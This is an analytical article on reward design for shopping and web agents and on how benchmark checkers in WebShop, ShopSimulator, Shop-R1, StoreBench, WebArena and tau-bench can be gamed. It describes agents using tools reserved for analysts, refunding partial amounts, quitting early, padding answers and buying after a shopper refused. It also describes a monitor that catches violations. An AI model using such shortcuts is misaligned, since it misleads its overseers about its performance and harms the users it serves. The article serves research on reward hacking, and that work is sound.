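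A very simple rule can earn a lot of partial credit. Yao and colleagues wrote one that pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. It scored 45.6, compared with 82.1 for expert human workers, but it succeeded on only 9.6% of requests, compared with their 59.6%. Since the rule never selects an option, all of its successes must have come on requests with no scored option.

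### What the agent learned

Yao and colleagues built their agent from two language models, one to write search queries and one to choose clicks. They first trained both to imitate 1,012 human demonstrations. They then trained the click model with reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps, using the formula as the reward. They kept the query model fixed because earlier work suggested that reinforcement learning could damage its language. The query model generated ten queries at a time, and the click model learned to pick one.

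An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse than the simple rule. When training started from the imitation agent, reinforcement learning raised the score from 59.9 to 62.4, but the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%.

These results do not establish that reinforcement learning made the agent less successful, because the imitation agent's success rate had a spread of 2.4 points over three training runs, six times the change. They are only moderate evidence that reinforcement learning raised the reward, since the gain in the score is not much larger than the 1.9-point spread in scores.

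The change in behaviour is much clearer. The average episode shortened from 9.4 steps to 4.8 (or 4.5, according to a table in the same paper), while expert workers took 11.3. A purchase needs at least three actions (a search, a click on a product and a click on "Buy"), so the trained agent was close to the minimum. It opened fewer products and made fewer searches than before. Its attribute, price and type scores all rose, but its option score, the share of requested options that it selected, fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for experts.

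Two episodes illustrate the agent's new habit. Asked for white blackout shades of a particular size, it searched once, opened one product and bought it without selecting a size or colour, and received a reward of 0.2. It did the same with the pillow cover and received 0.25. In both cases a worker looked further and received 1.

The team then tested its agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 of the test requests and no further training. Software translated each real page into WebShop's format and turned the agents' clicks back into web addresses. It intercepted the final clicks, so the agents bought nothing, and the researchers scored the intended purchases by hand with the same formula. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning.

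| Site | Score | Success rate | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 59.9 → 62.4 | 29.1% → 28.7% | 45.2 → 38.9 |
| Amazon | 61.5 → 65.9 | 27% → 25% | 53.7 → 47.0 |
| eBay | 58.2 → 62.3 | 21% → 21% | 52.3 → 39.5 |

On all three sites, the score rose, the success rate stayed level or dipped slightly, and the option score fell. The Amazon and eBay results are weak evidence on their own because a hundred requests is a small sample, but the agreement across sites makes chance a less likely explanation. It also suggests that the habit did not come from a quirk of the simulated store. On both real sites, most of the gain came from attributes, whose score rose by about 11 points on Amazon and 9 on eBay.

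Partial credit also exaggerates the trained agent's lead over the simple rule. On Amazon, the agent scored 20 points higher than the rule (65.9 against 45.8), but its success rate was only six percentage points higher (25% against 19%).

Partial credit may not be the whole reason for the shorter episodes. Yao and colleagues say the agent became greedier and explored less, and they suggest adding an exploration bonus. Reinforcement learning often narrows a policy's behaviour whatever the reward, and they did not train a comparison agent on a pass-or-fail reward. The sneaker calculation also explains why an agent would stop looking for other products, but not why it would fail to select an option on the page in front of it, which takes one click and can only raise the reward. Some of those failures probably occur because sellers' option names are often hard to match with the request.

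### How well the formula agreed with people

To check the formula, Yao and colleagues manually rescored 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by experts. The scorers gave separate marks for attributes, options, price and type and combined them as before, but they also accepted synonyms. They gave the point to a product described as "easy carry" when the request was for "lightweight", but not to a blue product when the request was for "cyan" and cyan was available. The scorers did not see the original rewards until they had finished.

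| Purchases | Points compared | Formula | Human scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | Overall | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| | Attributes | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| | Options | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| Experts | Overall | 81.5 | 89.9 |
| | Attributes | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| | Options | 56.1 | 66.8 |

The correlation between the formula's scores and the human scores was 0.856 for average workers and 0.773 for experts. It may be lower for experts partly because most of their purchases were good, so their scores varied less. For average workers, 87% of the formula's scores were within 10% of the human score. Most disagreements occurred because the formula failed to match synonyms and similar words.

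These errors are at least partial false fails. In a recorded episode with the same kind of error, the request was for a 150-foot HDMI cable and the buyer selected "150 feet", but the formula gave no credit for the option and the purchase received only a third of the full reward.

*Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* (Yang, Chen and Narasimhan) lists the gap between the formula and human evaluation among WebShop's main shortcomings. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, a 2023 master's thesis by Yang, one of WebShop's developers, describes a revised formula that accepts synonyms and searches the whole product text for a requested attribute or option. The revised formula gave the experts' purchases an average of 87.7, much closer to the human scorers' 89.9. Most of the remaining gap came from numbers written in different forms,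 such as "three" and "3", and from words with several meanings, such as "blue", where the synonym search could not distinguish the colour from the mood.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly close lower bound on real performance, because the human scorers never gave a purchase a lower score than the formula did. But their procedure made this result almost inevitable. The scorers used the same formula, with a new reason only to add points. They could not mark down a V-neck top for a request for an "o neck" if the worker who wrote the request had not ticked that detail. The check therefore measured how often the formula gives too little credit, and was very unlikely to find false passes.

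It also covered only purchases by people. The workers were instructed to aim for a high score, ignore product pictures and look for options that matched the request almost word for word, so they had some reason to buy whatever the formula would reward. But they were still trying to buy what the request described, and would have no reason to buy a set of lights for someone who wanted a remote control, even if the lights would score well.

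Training on the formula could make such purchases common, even if they were rare among the workers' 200 purchases. An agent might learn to prefer products with long, keyword-filled titles. Yang reports that the revised formula also never scored a purchase higher than the human scorers did, but that comparison used the same 200. Searching the whole product text may make false passes easier to find, because a product can now earn credit for "organic" wherever the word appears.

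A better check would take purchases from an agent before and after reinforcement learning, show people only the original request and the product, and ask whether they would keep the product. If the formula's score rose but the share of purchases people would keep did not, the agent would have learned to exploit the formula. The hand-scored tests on Amazon and eBay are similar, but the researchers scored the purchases with the same formula, so they could not find this kind of error.

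### A shopper that can see the reward

Yao and colleagues also tested a "choice oracle" to see how well a shopper could do with access to the hidden attributes and the reward. Given one search query, the oracle opens every product in the results, tries every combination of options, and buys whichever gives the highest reward, which can take thousands of steps. It succeeded on 85.4% of the tasks with the full request as the query, and on 87.8% with the experts' final queries. The simple rule, also using the full request, succeeded on 9.6%. The agents' main weakness was therefore choosing among the results, and better queries would have added little.

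The oracle is also a form of best-of-n that selects with the actual reward instead of a reward model. Yao and colleagues report that when the full request is the query, the target product is missing from the 50 results more than half of the time. The oracle must therefore have earned the full reward with some other product on at least 35% of the tasks. Many of these products may have been good alternatives, since many different shirts can satisfy a request for a red shirt. Others may have been mismatches like the cabinet lights. The paper does not report a human check of the oracle's purchases, which would have been a good test of what the formula accepts when products are chosen directly to maximize it.

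The size of this group is uncertain, because an appendix to Yang's thesis reports a success rate of only 52.6% for the oracle with the same query. The appendix describes a search of more than a hundred steps instead of thousands, so the figure may come from an earlier version that tried fewer combinations of options. At 52.6%, the oracle would have needed a substitute for the target on only a few percent of tasks.

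### Options that give the product away

Yao and colleagues point out another shortcut in their benchmark. Some options are so specific that they practically identify the product. Their example is "d17(dedicated right, back)", and another request asks for window film in the colour "91768059675860000". An agent might use such an option to find the product and ignore the rest of the request.

The shortcut should work because the search engine's index includes the text of the options, so a query with a rare string can put the one product that contains it at the top of the results. The worker wrote the request from that product's page, so its attributes and price will match as well. The agent then selects the option, buys the product and receives a reward of 1.

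The agent has bought the right product, so this isn't a false pass. It is more like the leaked answers that search agents find online, except that the clue is in the task itself. Learning to use such clues helps little with real shoppers, who rarely know a seller's internal code for a colour. Yao and colleagues mention the possibility as a limitation, but do not report how many requests contain such a clue or whether training made their agent rely on it more.

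### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WebShop, mainly to compare training algorithms, and some of them study which actions in an episode deserve credit. It is convenient because episodes are short, the store runs on the researcher's own computers, and computing the reward takes no calls to a judge model. AgentFly, a software library for training agents, includes a ready-made version of WebShop's reward. Agents now start from much more capable language models than in 2022.

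*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure instead of partial credit, so an agent that finds the right product but selects the wrong option receives 0. To give credit for the useful search that led to the product, the method combines several attempts at the same task. It treats attempts that reach the same page with the same options selected as being in the same state, and joins all the attempts into a map of states and the actions that connect them.

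Each state then gets a value based on its distance from a successful purchase. If the shortest known route from a state to success takes *d* steps, the value is γ^d, where γ is a number below 1. A state with no known route to success has a value of 0. The reward for an action is the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it.

In the sneakers example, suppose γ = 0.9 and one attempt opens a pair that comes in black and blue, selects that colour and buys it. Before the colour is selected, the product page is two steps from success, so its value is 0.81. Selecting the colour raises the value to 0.9 and therefore earns 0.09. A second attempt reaches the same page but buys the sneakers without selecting a colour. That purchase ends the episode in failure and earns −0.81, whereas it would have earned 0.75 under WebShop's original formula. The second attempt still gets credit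 for opening the right product, because the first attempt succeeded from that page.

Training combines these rewards with the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues tested the method with language models of several sizes on WebShop and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Averaged across the two, its success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher than GiGPO's. GiGPO is an earlier method that also compares actions from shared states but scores each action only by what happened later in the same attempt. The extra calculation added at most 2.4 seconds to each training step with a three-billion-parameter model. Like GRPO, the method provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

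Success rates from different studies are not always comparable, because WebShop can be run with catalogues of different sizes. According to Yao and colleagues' instructions for the code, the software loads only 1,000 products by default, and researchers have to change a setting to load all 1.18 million. A single search returns 50 results, which is 5% of the small catalogue but less than 0.005% of the full one. The small catalogue has far fewer near-matches to confuse an agent, though it may also have fewer acceptable substitutes for the target.

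The human success rate of 59.6% is also a loose standard. The best expert reached 69.5% and the weakest 10%, and Yao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to impatience. Some of the other failures were good purchases that the formula scored too low. An agent can outscore the experts by learning which words the formula rewards, without getting better at finding what people want.

A pass-or-fail reward removes the incentive to settle for the white sneakers, but passing still depends on the same matching. The cabinet lights still earn 1, and the 150-foot cable now earns 0 because the agent loses the whole reward when the matching misses a synonym. Later shopping benchmarks have changed the matching, usually to make it stricter.

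## Shopping rewards since WebShop: stricter scoring and new shortcuts

WebShop's partial credit rewards near-misses, while a pass-or-fail reward gives no training signal when every attempt fails. As a compromise, *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the parts of the score instead of adding them.

### Adding or multiplying

ShopSimulator is a simulated store that researchers at Alibaba built from listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The training experiments used a catalogue of about 24,000 products, with around 120 similar items in each of the smallest sub-categories, so much of the task is telling near-identical products apart. Annotators wrote each request for one target product and checked that no similar product fully satisfied it. In some tasks the agent receives the whole request at once, while in others it has to question a shopper simulated by a language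 model, who starts with a vague request and gives details only when asked. Either kind of task can include a profile of the shopper's long-term preferences.

The loose reward is WebShop's formula, which averages the matches on attributes, options and price and multiplies the result by a category factor. The strict reward multiplies all the parts together:

strict reward = category factor × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price met

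One request is for genuine, cushioned, wear-resistant, unisex badminton shoes in blue and white, size 40, for at most 550 yuan. Suppose this counts as four attributes, two options and a price limit, and that the agent buys the right kind of product, so the category factor is 1.

| Purchase | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 1 | 1 |
| One attribute missing | 0.86 | 0.75 |
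| Wrong size | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Wrong size and wrong colour | 0.71 | 0 |
| Over the price limit | 0.86 | 0 |

Under the loose reward, each mismatch removes one seventh of the full score. Under the strict reward, the wrong size removes half, because size is one of only two options. This is closer to the shopper's view, although half is still a generous score for shoes that don't fit. The strict reward also changes when the agent should settle for an imperfect match. If it has found the wrong-size pair and would score zero after a failed search, it should keep searching under the loose reward only if the chance of finding a complete match is above 86%. Under the strict reward, the threshold is 50%.

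Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B using GRPO without a KL penalty. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight attempts per task. The table gives the success rate in each setting, including results for a version first trained to imitate 6,000 successful episodes by GPT-4.1.

| Setting | Untrained | Loose reward | Strict reward | Imitation, then strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
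| Full request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
| Full request and profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Conversation and profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The strict reward did better in three settings and tied in the fourth. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck effect. The weakest part of the purchase limits a multiplied score, so improving that part raises the score most. For these agents, the options were usually the weakest part. Correcting the shoe size adds 0.5 to the strict reward but only 0.14 to the loose one.

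However, the agents trained on the strict reward also scored higher on the loose reward in all four settings (53.9 against 49.6 in conversations without a profile, for example). If the loose reward's only flaw were that it gives credit for near-misses, agents trained on it should have scored higher on it. The strict reward seems to have been easier to learn from within 200 steps, regardless of whether it is the better target. The evidence is thin, because Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting with no spread across repeated runs, and compare the two rewards only on agents without imitation training. They argue that a pass-or-fail reward would make learning in stages difficult, but did not train an agent on one.

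With the full request and a profile, imitation followed by the strict reward raised the success rate from 31.0% to 57.3%, the best result in the table, but the share of episodes that ended in a purchase fell from 97.7% to 83.1%. About 69% of this agent's purchases were completely right, up from 32%. Many shoppers would welcome an agent that buys nothing when it can't find the right product, but the reward doesn't encourage this, since a poor purchase never scores below no purchase. The agent may have kept looking for a perfect match until it ran out of steps.

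Multiplying does not improve the matching itself. ShopSimulator takes its category test from WebShop, so WebShop's cabinet lights would receive the full score under either formula.

### The easiest action to imitate

In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to predict what a real customer would do next. A company could use such a model to simulate its customers. The correct action is whatever the customer did, even if it was a poor way to shop.

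The data came from 52,137 sessions on a large shopping site. At each step the model receives the pages and actions so far and predicts whether the customer will type a search, click on something, or close the browser ("terminate"). To predict a click exactly, the model must also name the right element on a page that may have thousands, while "terminate" requires no further details.

An all-or-nothing reward therefore favours "terminate" even when the customer is unlikely to leave. Suppose the model assigns a 70% chance to a click and a 20% chance to leaving, and names the right element one time in ten. Predicting a click earns 0.07 on average, while predicting "terminate" earns 0.20. GRPO can add to the bias. If the customer clicked and every attempt names the wrong element, the group earns 0 and produces no update. If the customer left, training reinforces the attempts that answered "terminate"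 if others in the group did not.

Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a layered reward. A response earns 0.5 for a valid format and another 0.3 for the right type of action. A click earns 0.2 more for including an element name, and a search earns similar amounts for filling in its fields. The largest part depends on how similar the predicted text is to the customer's, and counts only above a threshold such as 0.75. They multiplied this part by 1,000 because it is much harder to earn, and call this difficulty-aware reward scaling. A correct "terminate" earns 0.8 and an exactly correct click earns 1,001. A small extra term rewards the model for being confident in its stated reason.

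The next table compares versions of a three-billion-parameter model that all started with imitation training and kept the format and confidence rewards. F1 here is calculated over action types and is low when the model neglects some of them.

| Reward for the action | Exact action correct | Type of action correct | F1 for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 27.0% | 27.5% | 12.1% |
| Layered, without the multiplier | 27.8% | 27.2% | 11.7% |
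| Layered, with the multiplier | 27.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models in the first two rows had drifted towards "terminate", and the numbers suggest that they predicted little else. Customers left in 512 of the 1,879 test cases, so a model that always answered "terminate" would get the type right 27.2% of the time. Its F1, weighted by how common each action is, would be 11.7%. (The second row can't be entirely right, because an exact match requires the right type.)

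The all-or-nothing reward did not always have this effect. In a separate run without the format and confidence rewards, the model got 46% of the "terminate" cases right, slightly fewer than after imitation alone. Its overall accuracy also barely changed, so the reward may have been too sparse for it to learn the shortcut.

The experiment shows that the multiplier helped, but it is less clear why. Zhang and colleagues say that it makes repeated "terminate" answers uncompetitive, but in the example above the layered reward already favours the click without it, by 0.92 to 0.56. GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their spread, so if one attempt in four names the right element and the others name wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the correct click earned 2 or 1,001.

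The multiplier weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it. The final model was right in 82% of the cases where the customer left, but in only about 7.5% of those where the customer clicked or searched. Its exact accuracy of 27.7% is hardly better than always answering "terminate". About four-fifths of its gain over imitation alone, which had reached 16.8%, came from "terminate" cases. A version with half a billion parameters had the same exact accuracy and got 97% of the "terminate" cases right. Exact accuracy was nearly the same in every row of the table, so none of this would have been visible from that score alone.

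### The right product by a forbidden route

A shopping agent can also break a rule to reach a suitable purchase and still earn the full reward. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps WebShop's purchase reward and gives the agent two extra tools. The first, Choice Oracle, scores the products on the results page against the request and recommends options. The second, Advanced Search, queries the store's internal database. The documentation reserves both tools for human analysts and does not authorise them for ordinary shopping, but the agent can still call them.

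In one recorded episode, the request was for a pink youth-fit T-shirt in size 3T for under $50. The agent searched once and called Choice Oracle, which gave a Disney shirt a match score of 1.000 and listed the options to select. The agent selected them and bought the shirt. The formula cannot detect the violation because the purchase is its only input from the episode.

Li and colleagues count forbidden calls per episode. They also report compliant success, the share of episodes that end in a fully successful purchase without any forbidden call.

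| Model | Forbidden calls, untrained | Forbidden calls, purchase reward | Compliant success, purchase reward | Compliant success, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.17 | 1.02 | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.52 | 1.05 | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.0% | 85.9% |

The models already used the forbidden tools before training, and did so more often than afterward. Training on the purchase reward made this habit efficient, with the trained agents calling Choice Oracle about once per episode and almost never using Advanced Search. Calls per episode don't measure the share of episodes with a violation, but since compliant success was at or near zero, almost every fully successful purchase must have involved a forbidden tool. "Deception" is a strong word for this, because the agent only buys a product and never has to tell the user how it chose.

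The remedy adds a second model, the monitor, which receives the whole trajectory. The monitor either reports no problem or makes an accusation, for which it must quote the agent's action, quote the rule or other evidence, and explain the conflict in one sentence. Software checks that the quotations appear word for word. A third model, which stays fixed, then scores how well they support the accusation, from −1 for a fabricated one to 1 for a clear violation. The monitor is trained on this score, so it loses by accusing the agent falsely, and it also loses by missing a real problem. The agent's reward becomes

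reward = purchase reward − λ × accusation score (counted as 0 if negative)

The purchase reward cannot exceed 1, so when λ is above 1, a clear violation always makes the total reward negative. If λ is 1.2, a perfect purchase with Choice Oracle earns −0.2, while an honest purchase with one mismatch in four earns 0.75. The monitor and the agent train in turns, so the monitor can adapt if the agent finds a way around it.

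With this remedy, forbidden calls fell to nearly zero in all three models. The benefit of training the monitor varied by model. With a frozen monitor of the same design, compliant success was 0% for Gemma-3-4B and 14.1% for Qwen3-4B, far below the results in the table. For Qwen3-8B it was 80.5%, compared with 85.9% with the trained monitor, a difference within the margins of error. The count of forbidden calls can also be misleading on its own. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to monitor its own reasoning, it stopped using the tools but never completed a fully successful purchase.

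A developer could solve this problem much more easily by removing the tools, or by giving a reward of 0 to any episode with a forbidden call, since the store logs every call. Li and colleagues used the logs only to measure the results because they wanted a method for violations that nobody has listed in advance. WebShop tests this only partly, because the rule was already in the tool documentation, where the monitor could quote it.

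### Looking for exploits before training

In Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, the agent runs a shop. It manages a fictional online clothing store through 29 tools for jobs such as pricing, shipping, refunds and restocking. Most tasks last 30 to 45 simulated days, in half-day periods, and the reward covers the whole stretch:

reward = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

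The business score is the growth in the store's net assets, scaled from 0 to 1 against the results of simple scripted policies. Reliability averages on-time shipping and the handling of returns. Continuity is the share of periods in which the agent was present.

The team examined 756 trials on an early version and searched the code for flaws. They catalogued seven exploits, five of which appear in the table.

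| Flaw in the early version | What earned credit | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity counted only the periods played | Quitting after 5 of 60 periods, with full continuity | Divide by all the periods in the task |
| Ending the episode cancelled open orders without a fine | Leaving orders unshipped | Enforce every obligation due by the end |
| The on-time rate ignored orders that the platform shipped because the agent was late | Shipping one order on time and neglecting the rest | Count those orders as late |
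| Any refund above a minimum share earned full credit | Refunding 80 cents on the dollar | Give credit in proportion to the refund |
| Demand depended on the median price of all sizes, even those out of stock | Listing a cheap size that nobody could buy and raising the other prices | Use only sizes in stock |

Of the other two shortcuts, one let an agent avoid listing fees by republishing an old product, and the other let it create spendable cash by refunding a sale before the payment arrived.

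No agent learned these exploits by training on the reward, but some were common in the trials. In 478 of the 756 trials, the agent escaped at least five obligations when the episode ended, and in 16 it quit early and still received full continuity. Many of the 478 may have run out of time with orders open, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents cheated. Even so, reinforcement learning would have had many examples to start from.

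Raghuvanshi and colleagues also found two bugs that penalized agents for handling refunds correctly. If the agent refunded a customer in instalments, the return never counted as resolved, which affected 4,965 returns. Some payments also included fractions of a cent, so the default full refund could round up to more than the customer had paid. The payment system then rejected it but accepted smaller refunds. Combined with the flaw in refund credit, this second bug would have been an effective way to teach an agent to short-change customers, because the full refund could fail while the 80-cent refund earned full marks.

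The team wrote a regression test for each exploit, an automatic check that the exploit no longer works, and all the tests run whenever someone changes the code. They also wrote a scripted "exploiter" that tries every catalogued exploit each time they recalibrate the scores. The exploiter now averages 0.04, against 0.46 to 0.76 for scripted policies that trade without exploits. These checks stop old exploits from coming back, but they cannot detect an exploit that nobody has found. In a small search for new ones, the team ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing (repeatedly keeping small changes that raise the score) on one task. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40 respectively, well below the pass mark of 0.72.

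Raghuvanshi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on five short tasks with GRPO. The official reward gave no learning signal in the first four steps, because almost every attempt lost money and the business score cannot fall below 0. They let the score fall as low as −2 during training, so that a small loss scored better than a large one. On 11 tasks not used in training, the average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. Most of the improvement came from shipping on time and handling returns, while pricing and restocking changed little. In 8 of 99 episodes, the trained agent stopped using its tools after about twelve periods, which the original model never did. The team reports no new exploit from this run, but 1,080 training episodes are a fairly light test of a reward.

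### What a matching purchase leaves out

StoreBench limits an agent's effort by deducting every tool call except a status check from a fixed budget. In WebShop and ShopSimulator, a purchase after thirty steps scores the same as one after five, and the price doesn't affect the score as long as it is within the price limit.

The reward also leaves out the route to the purchase, as the forbidden tools show. *Shopping Companion* (2026) rewards each tool call by comparing it with annotated correct calls, and separately has a judge score the recommended product. A forbidden call would presumably receive no reward under this scheme, but a sensible route that the annotators did not foresee may lose credit too.

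ShopSimulator has a simulated shopper who can refuse a purchase, but the refusal does not affect the reward, so an agent that ignores it and happens to buy the target product still earns a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4's failed episodes and found that in nearly 80% of its errors at the point of purchase, it bought without confirming the details or after the shopper had said no. The instructions they gave the agent are partly responsible. The agent is told to get the shopper's agreement before buying, but also that if the shopper says goodbye, it should buy the most suitable product without asking.

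In *AcCoRD* (2026), an evaluation built on WebShop, the agent has to ask a simulated user about the desired attributes, options and budget. Some of the user's preferences are soft, meaning a substitute is acceptable but satisfies them less. Others are impossible to meet, and the user falls back on a second choice after the agent fails to find the first. A language model then judges the product against each preference, and can accept "x-large" for "XL".

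Real purchases are another possible source of reward. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) takes sessions in which users of deployed shopping agents bought something and uses the purchased product as the training target. The paper describes purchases as reliable evidence that an agent met the user's needs, which seems too strong, since people return things and sometimes buy what an assistant pushes. A better product that the person never saw would earn no credit. This stage of training also leaves out sessions without a purchase, so it has no examples in which the right advice was to buy nothing.

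*E-GenRM* (2026) trains a reward model for shopping agents on shopping histories from across a whole app, including shopping done without an agent. Training rewards the model for correct preference judgments and checks its factual claims against the visible evidence. This should help against invented product features, but it offers less protection against misleading listings, because sellers choose most of the evidence visible in a shop.

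Even accurate listings can steer an agent away from the best product. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses marketplaces with one product that is verifiably best for the user, then adds sponsored placements, fees that appear late in the purchase, and preselected bundles. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark for personal agents, reports that the rate at which agents buy the best product collapses under these tactics, even though the sales cues are truthful. *Don't Click That* (2026) trains web agents to resist deceptive interfaces.

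An agent trained on WebShop's formula would have little incentive to resist such tactics. A sponsored product that meets the request earns a reward of 1 even if an identical one costs half as much, and the formula has no term for fees revealed late in the purchase or for unwanted extras. A reward based on the best available product would penalise all three. Computing that reward requires knowing which product is best, which is possible in a constructed marketplace but rarely on a live shopping site.

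## WebArena: programs that check whether a task is done

A developer who controls the whole website can check what an agent changed there instead of relying on the agent's report. WebArena does this for shops, forums and other sites. Each task comes with a program that checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. Researchers first used these programs to test finished agents and later to train new ones. Audits have found that the programs reject many correct attempts and accept some wrong ones.

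### The sites and the tasks

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their sites from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. The four main sites are an online shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of GitLab (where programmers store code and track work), and the system that staff use to manage an online store. The agent can also use a map, a copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals. Researchers run everything on their own computers, so an agent can delete a review without affecting anyone. They can also reset the sites to the same starting state, which restores the review for the next agent.

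The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each pair of sites makes a different task. In some tasks the agent must find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others it must find a page or change something, for example by editing a file or placing an order. Five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks. The best agent in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the full set.

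### Three kinds of check

WebArena can check the text of the answer, the address of the final page, and the state of a page or database. It has three ways to check the text. The table gives an example of each check.

| Check | Example task | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" |
| Answer: required phrases | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
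| Answer: model-based match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | A language model (originally GPT-4) decides that the answer means 2h58min on foot and 21min by car |
| Page address | Open the merge requests assigned to me | The final address is the list for this user |
| Page or database state | Post a question about whether I need a car in NYC | The latest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

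A task can use more than one check, and as *Secure-CUA* (2026) explains, it succeeds only if the agent meets every requirement. If each check returns 1 or 0, then

reward = answer check × address check × state check

with any check that the task doesn't use left out. WebArena therefore gives no partial credit, unlike WebShop. An agent that finds Sean Miller's name but not his email gets 0.

An agent might find Sean Miller by opening the store's customer list, filtering it by phone number, and reading the matching row. The checker only searches the final answer for the two phrases, however the agent found them. "The customer is Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com)" passes, and so does a copy of the whole customer list if it includes both phrases.

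The forum task requires more work after the agent stops:

1. The software finds the address of the user's latest post.
2. It opens that page and extracts the text of the post.
3. It tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York forum.
4. It tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

This check is stronger than asking the agent whether it posted the question, because an agent that falsely claims to have posted it will fail. But it still depends on particular words. "Do I need a car in New York City?" is a good post that fails the fourth test. "Nobody should own a car in NYC" passes all the tests, though it isn't a question.

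The state check also covers only the part of the site that its author expected to change. If the agent posts the right question but also deletes one of the user's older posts, it still passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list this among WebArena's weaknesses. They also point out that the forum limits how often users can act, so an agent may fail because the site blocked it.

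### Long answers and extra words

Required phrases and exact match tend to make opposite mistakes. The required-phrase check can pass an answer that lists many candidates, so it rewards padding. Cover exact match has the same flaw, and it led search agents to write very long answers in training. Padding may be even easier for a web agent, which can copy a whole table from the page. The required-phrase check also ignores negation, so "The customer is not Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com)" would pass.

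Exact match rejects lists of possible answers, but it can also reject a correct answer with extra words, such as "The customer with the most cancellations is Samantha Jones." Many WebArena tasks did not include an instruction to return only the name, so a full sentence was a reasonable reply.

Reinforcement learning would probably remove this kind of false fail. Suppose two of four attempts identify Samantha Jones, but only one gives the bare name and passes. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other correct one gets −0.58, so the agent learns to answer tersely. This does little harm to users, but it raises the success rate without making the agent better at finding the customer, and a reader of the final score couldn't tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

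Model-based matching was meant to handle answers that people can phrase in many ways. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at it, but Zhu and colleagues describe a serious error. The agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the model marked it correct.

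### Passing by doing nothing

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, the shop's site gives no phone number, so an agent asked for one should answer "N/A" or an equivalent. Zhou and colleagues included such tasks to test whether agents would invent an answer.

Their percentages imply 36 of these tasks, or 4.4% of the total. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing also passes 4.4% of the tasks, because the model-based match accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". In the 2023 tests, a real agent based on a Google model scored 5.05%.

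A second result from 2023 shows that an agent can earn credit by tending to give up. When the instructions told the GPT-4 agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, it correctly rejected 28 of the 36 impossible tasks but also wrongly rejected 54.9% of the feasible ones. About three in ten of its successes were refusals. Without that instruction, it rejected only 16 of the impossible tasks but completed 34 more of the feasible ones.

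The same flaw is much larger in tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Success depends mainly on whether the company's database ends in the right state. In 38% of airline tasks and 6% of shop tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues wrote an agent that does nothing and returns immediately. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same research, Zhu said that an agent based on GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini-high each scored 35% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues also wrote an agent that prints all the data it can reach, which scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. It gained the extra points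 on tasks whose only other requirement was a phrase that appears somewhere in the database.

The auditors wrote these agents by hand, but ending an episode early takes no skill, so a policy will sometimes do it by chance. If three of four attempts wrongly issue the refund and the fourth stops without replying, the fourth gets the only positive update. The checker gives the same reward to a careful agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable, and explains this to the customer.

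### What reviews of failed attempts found

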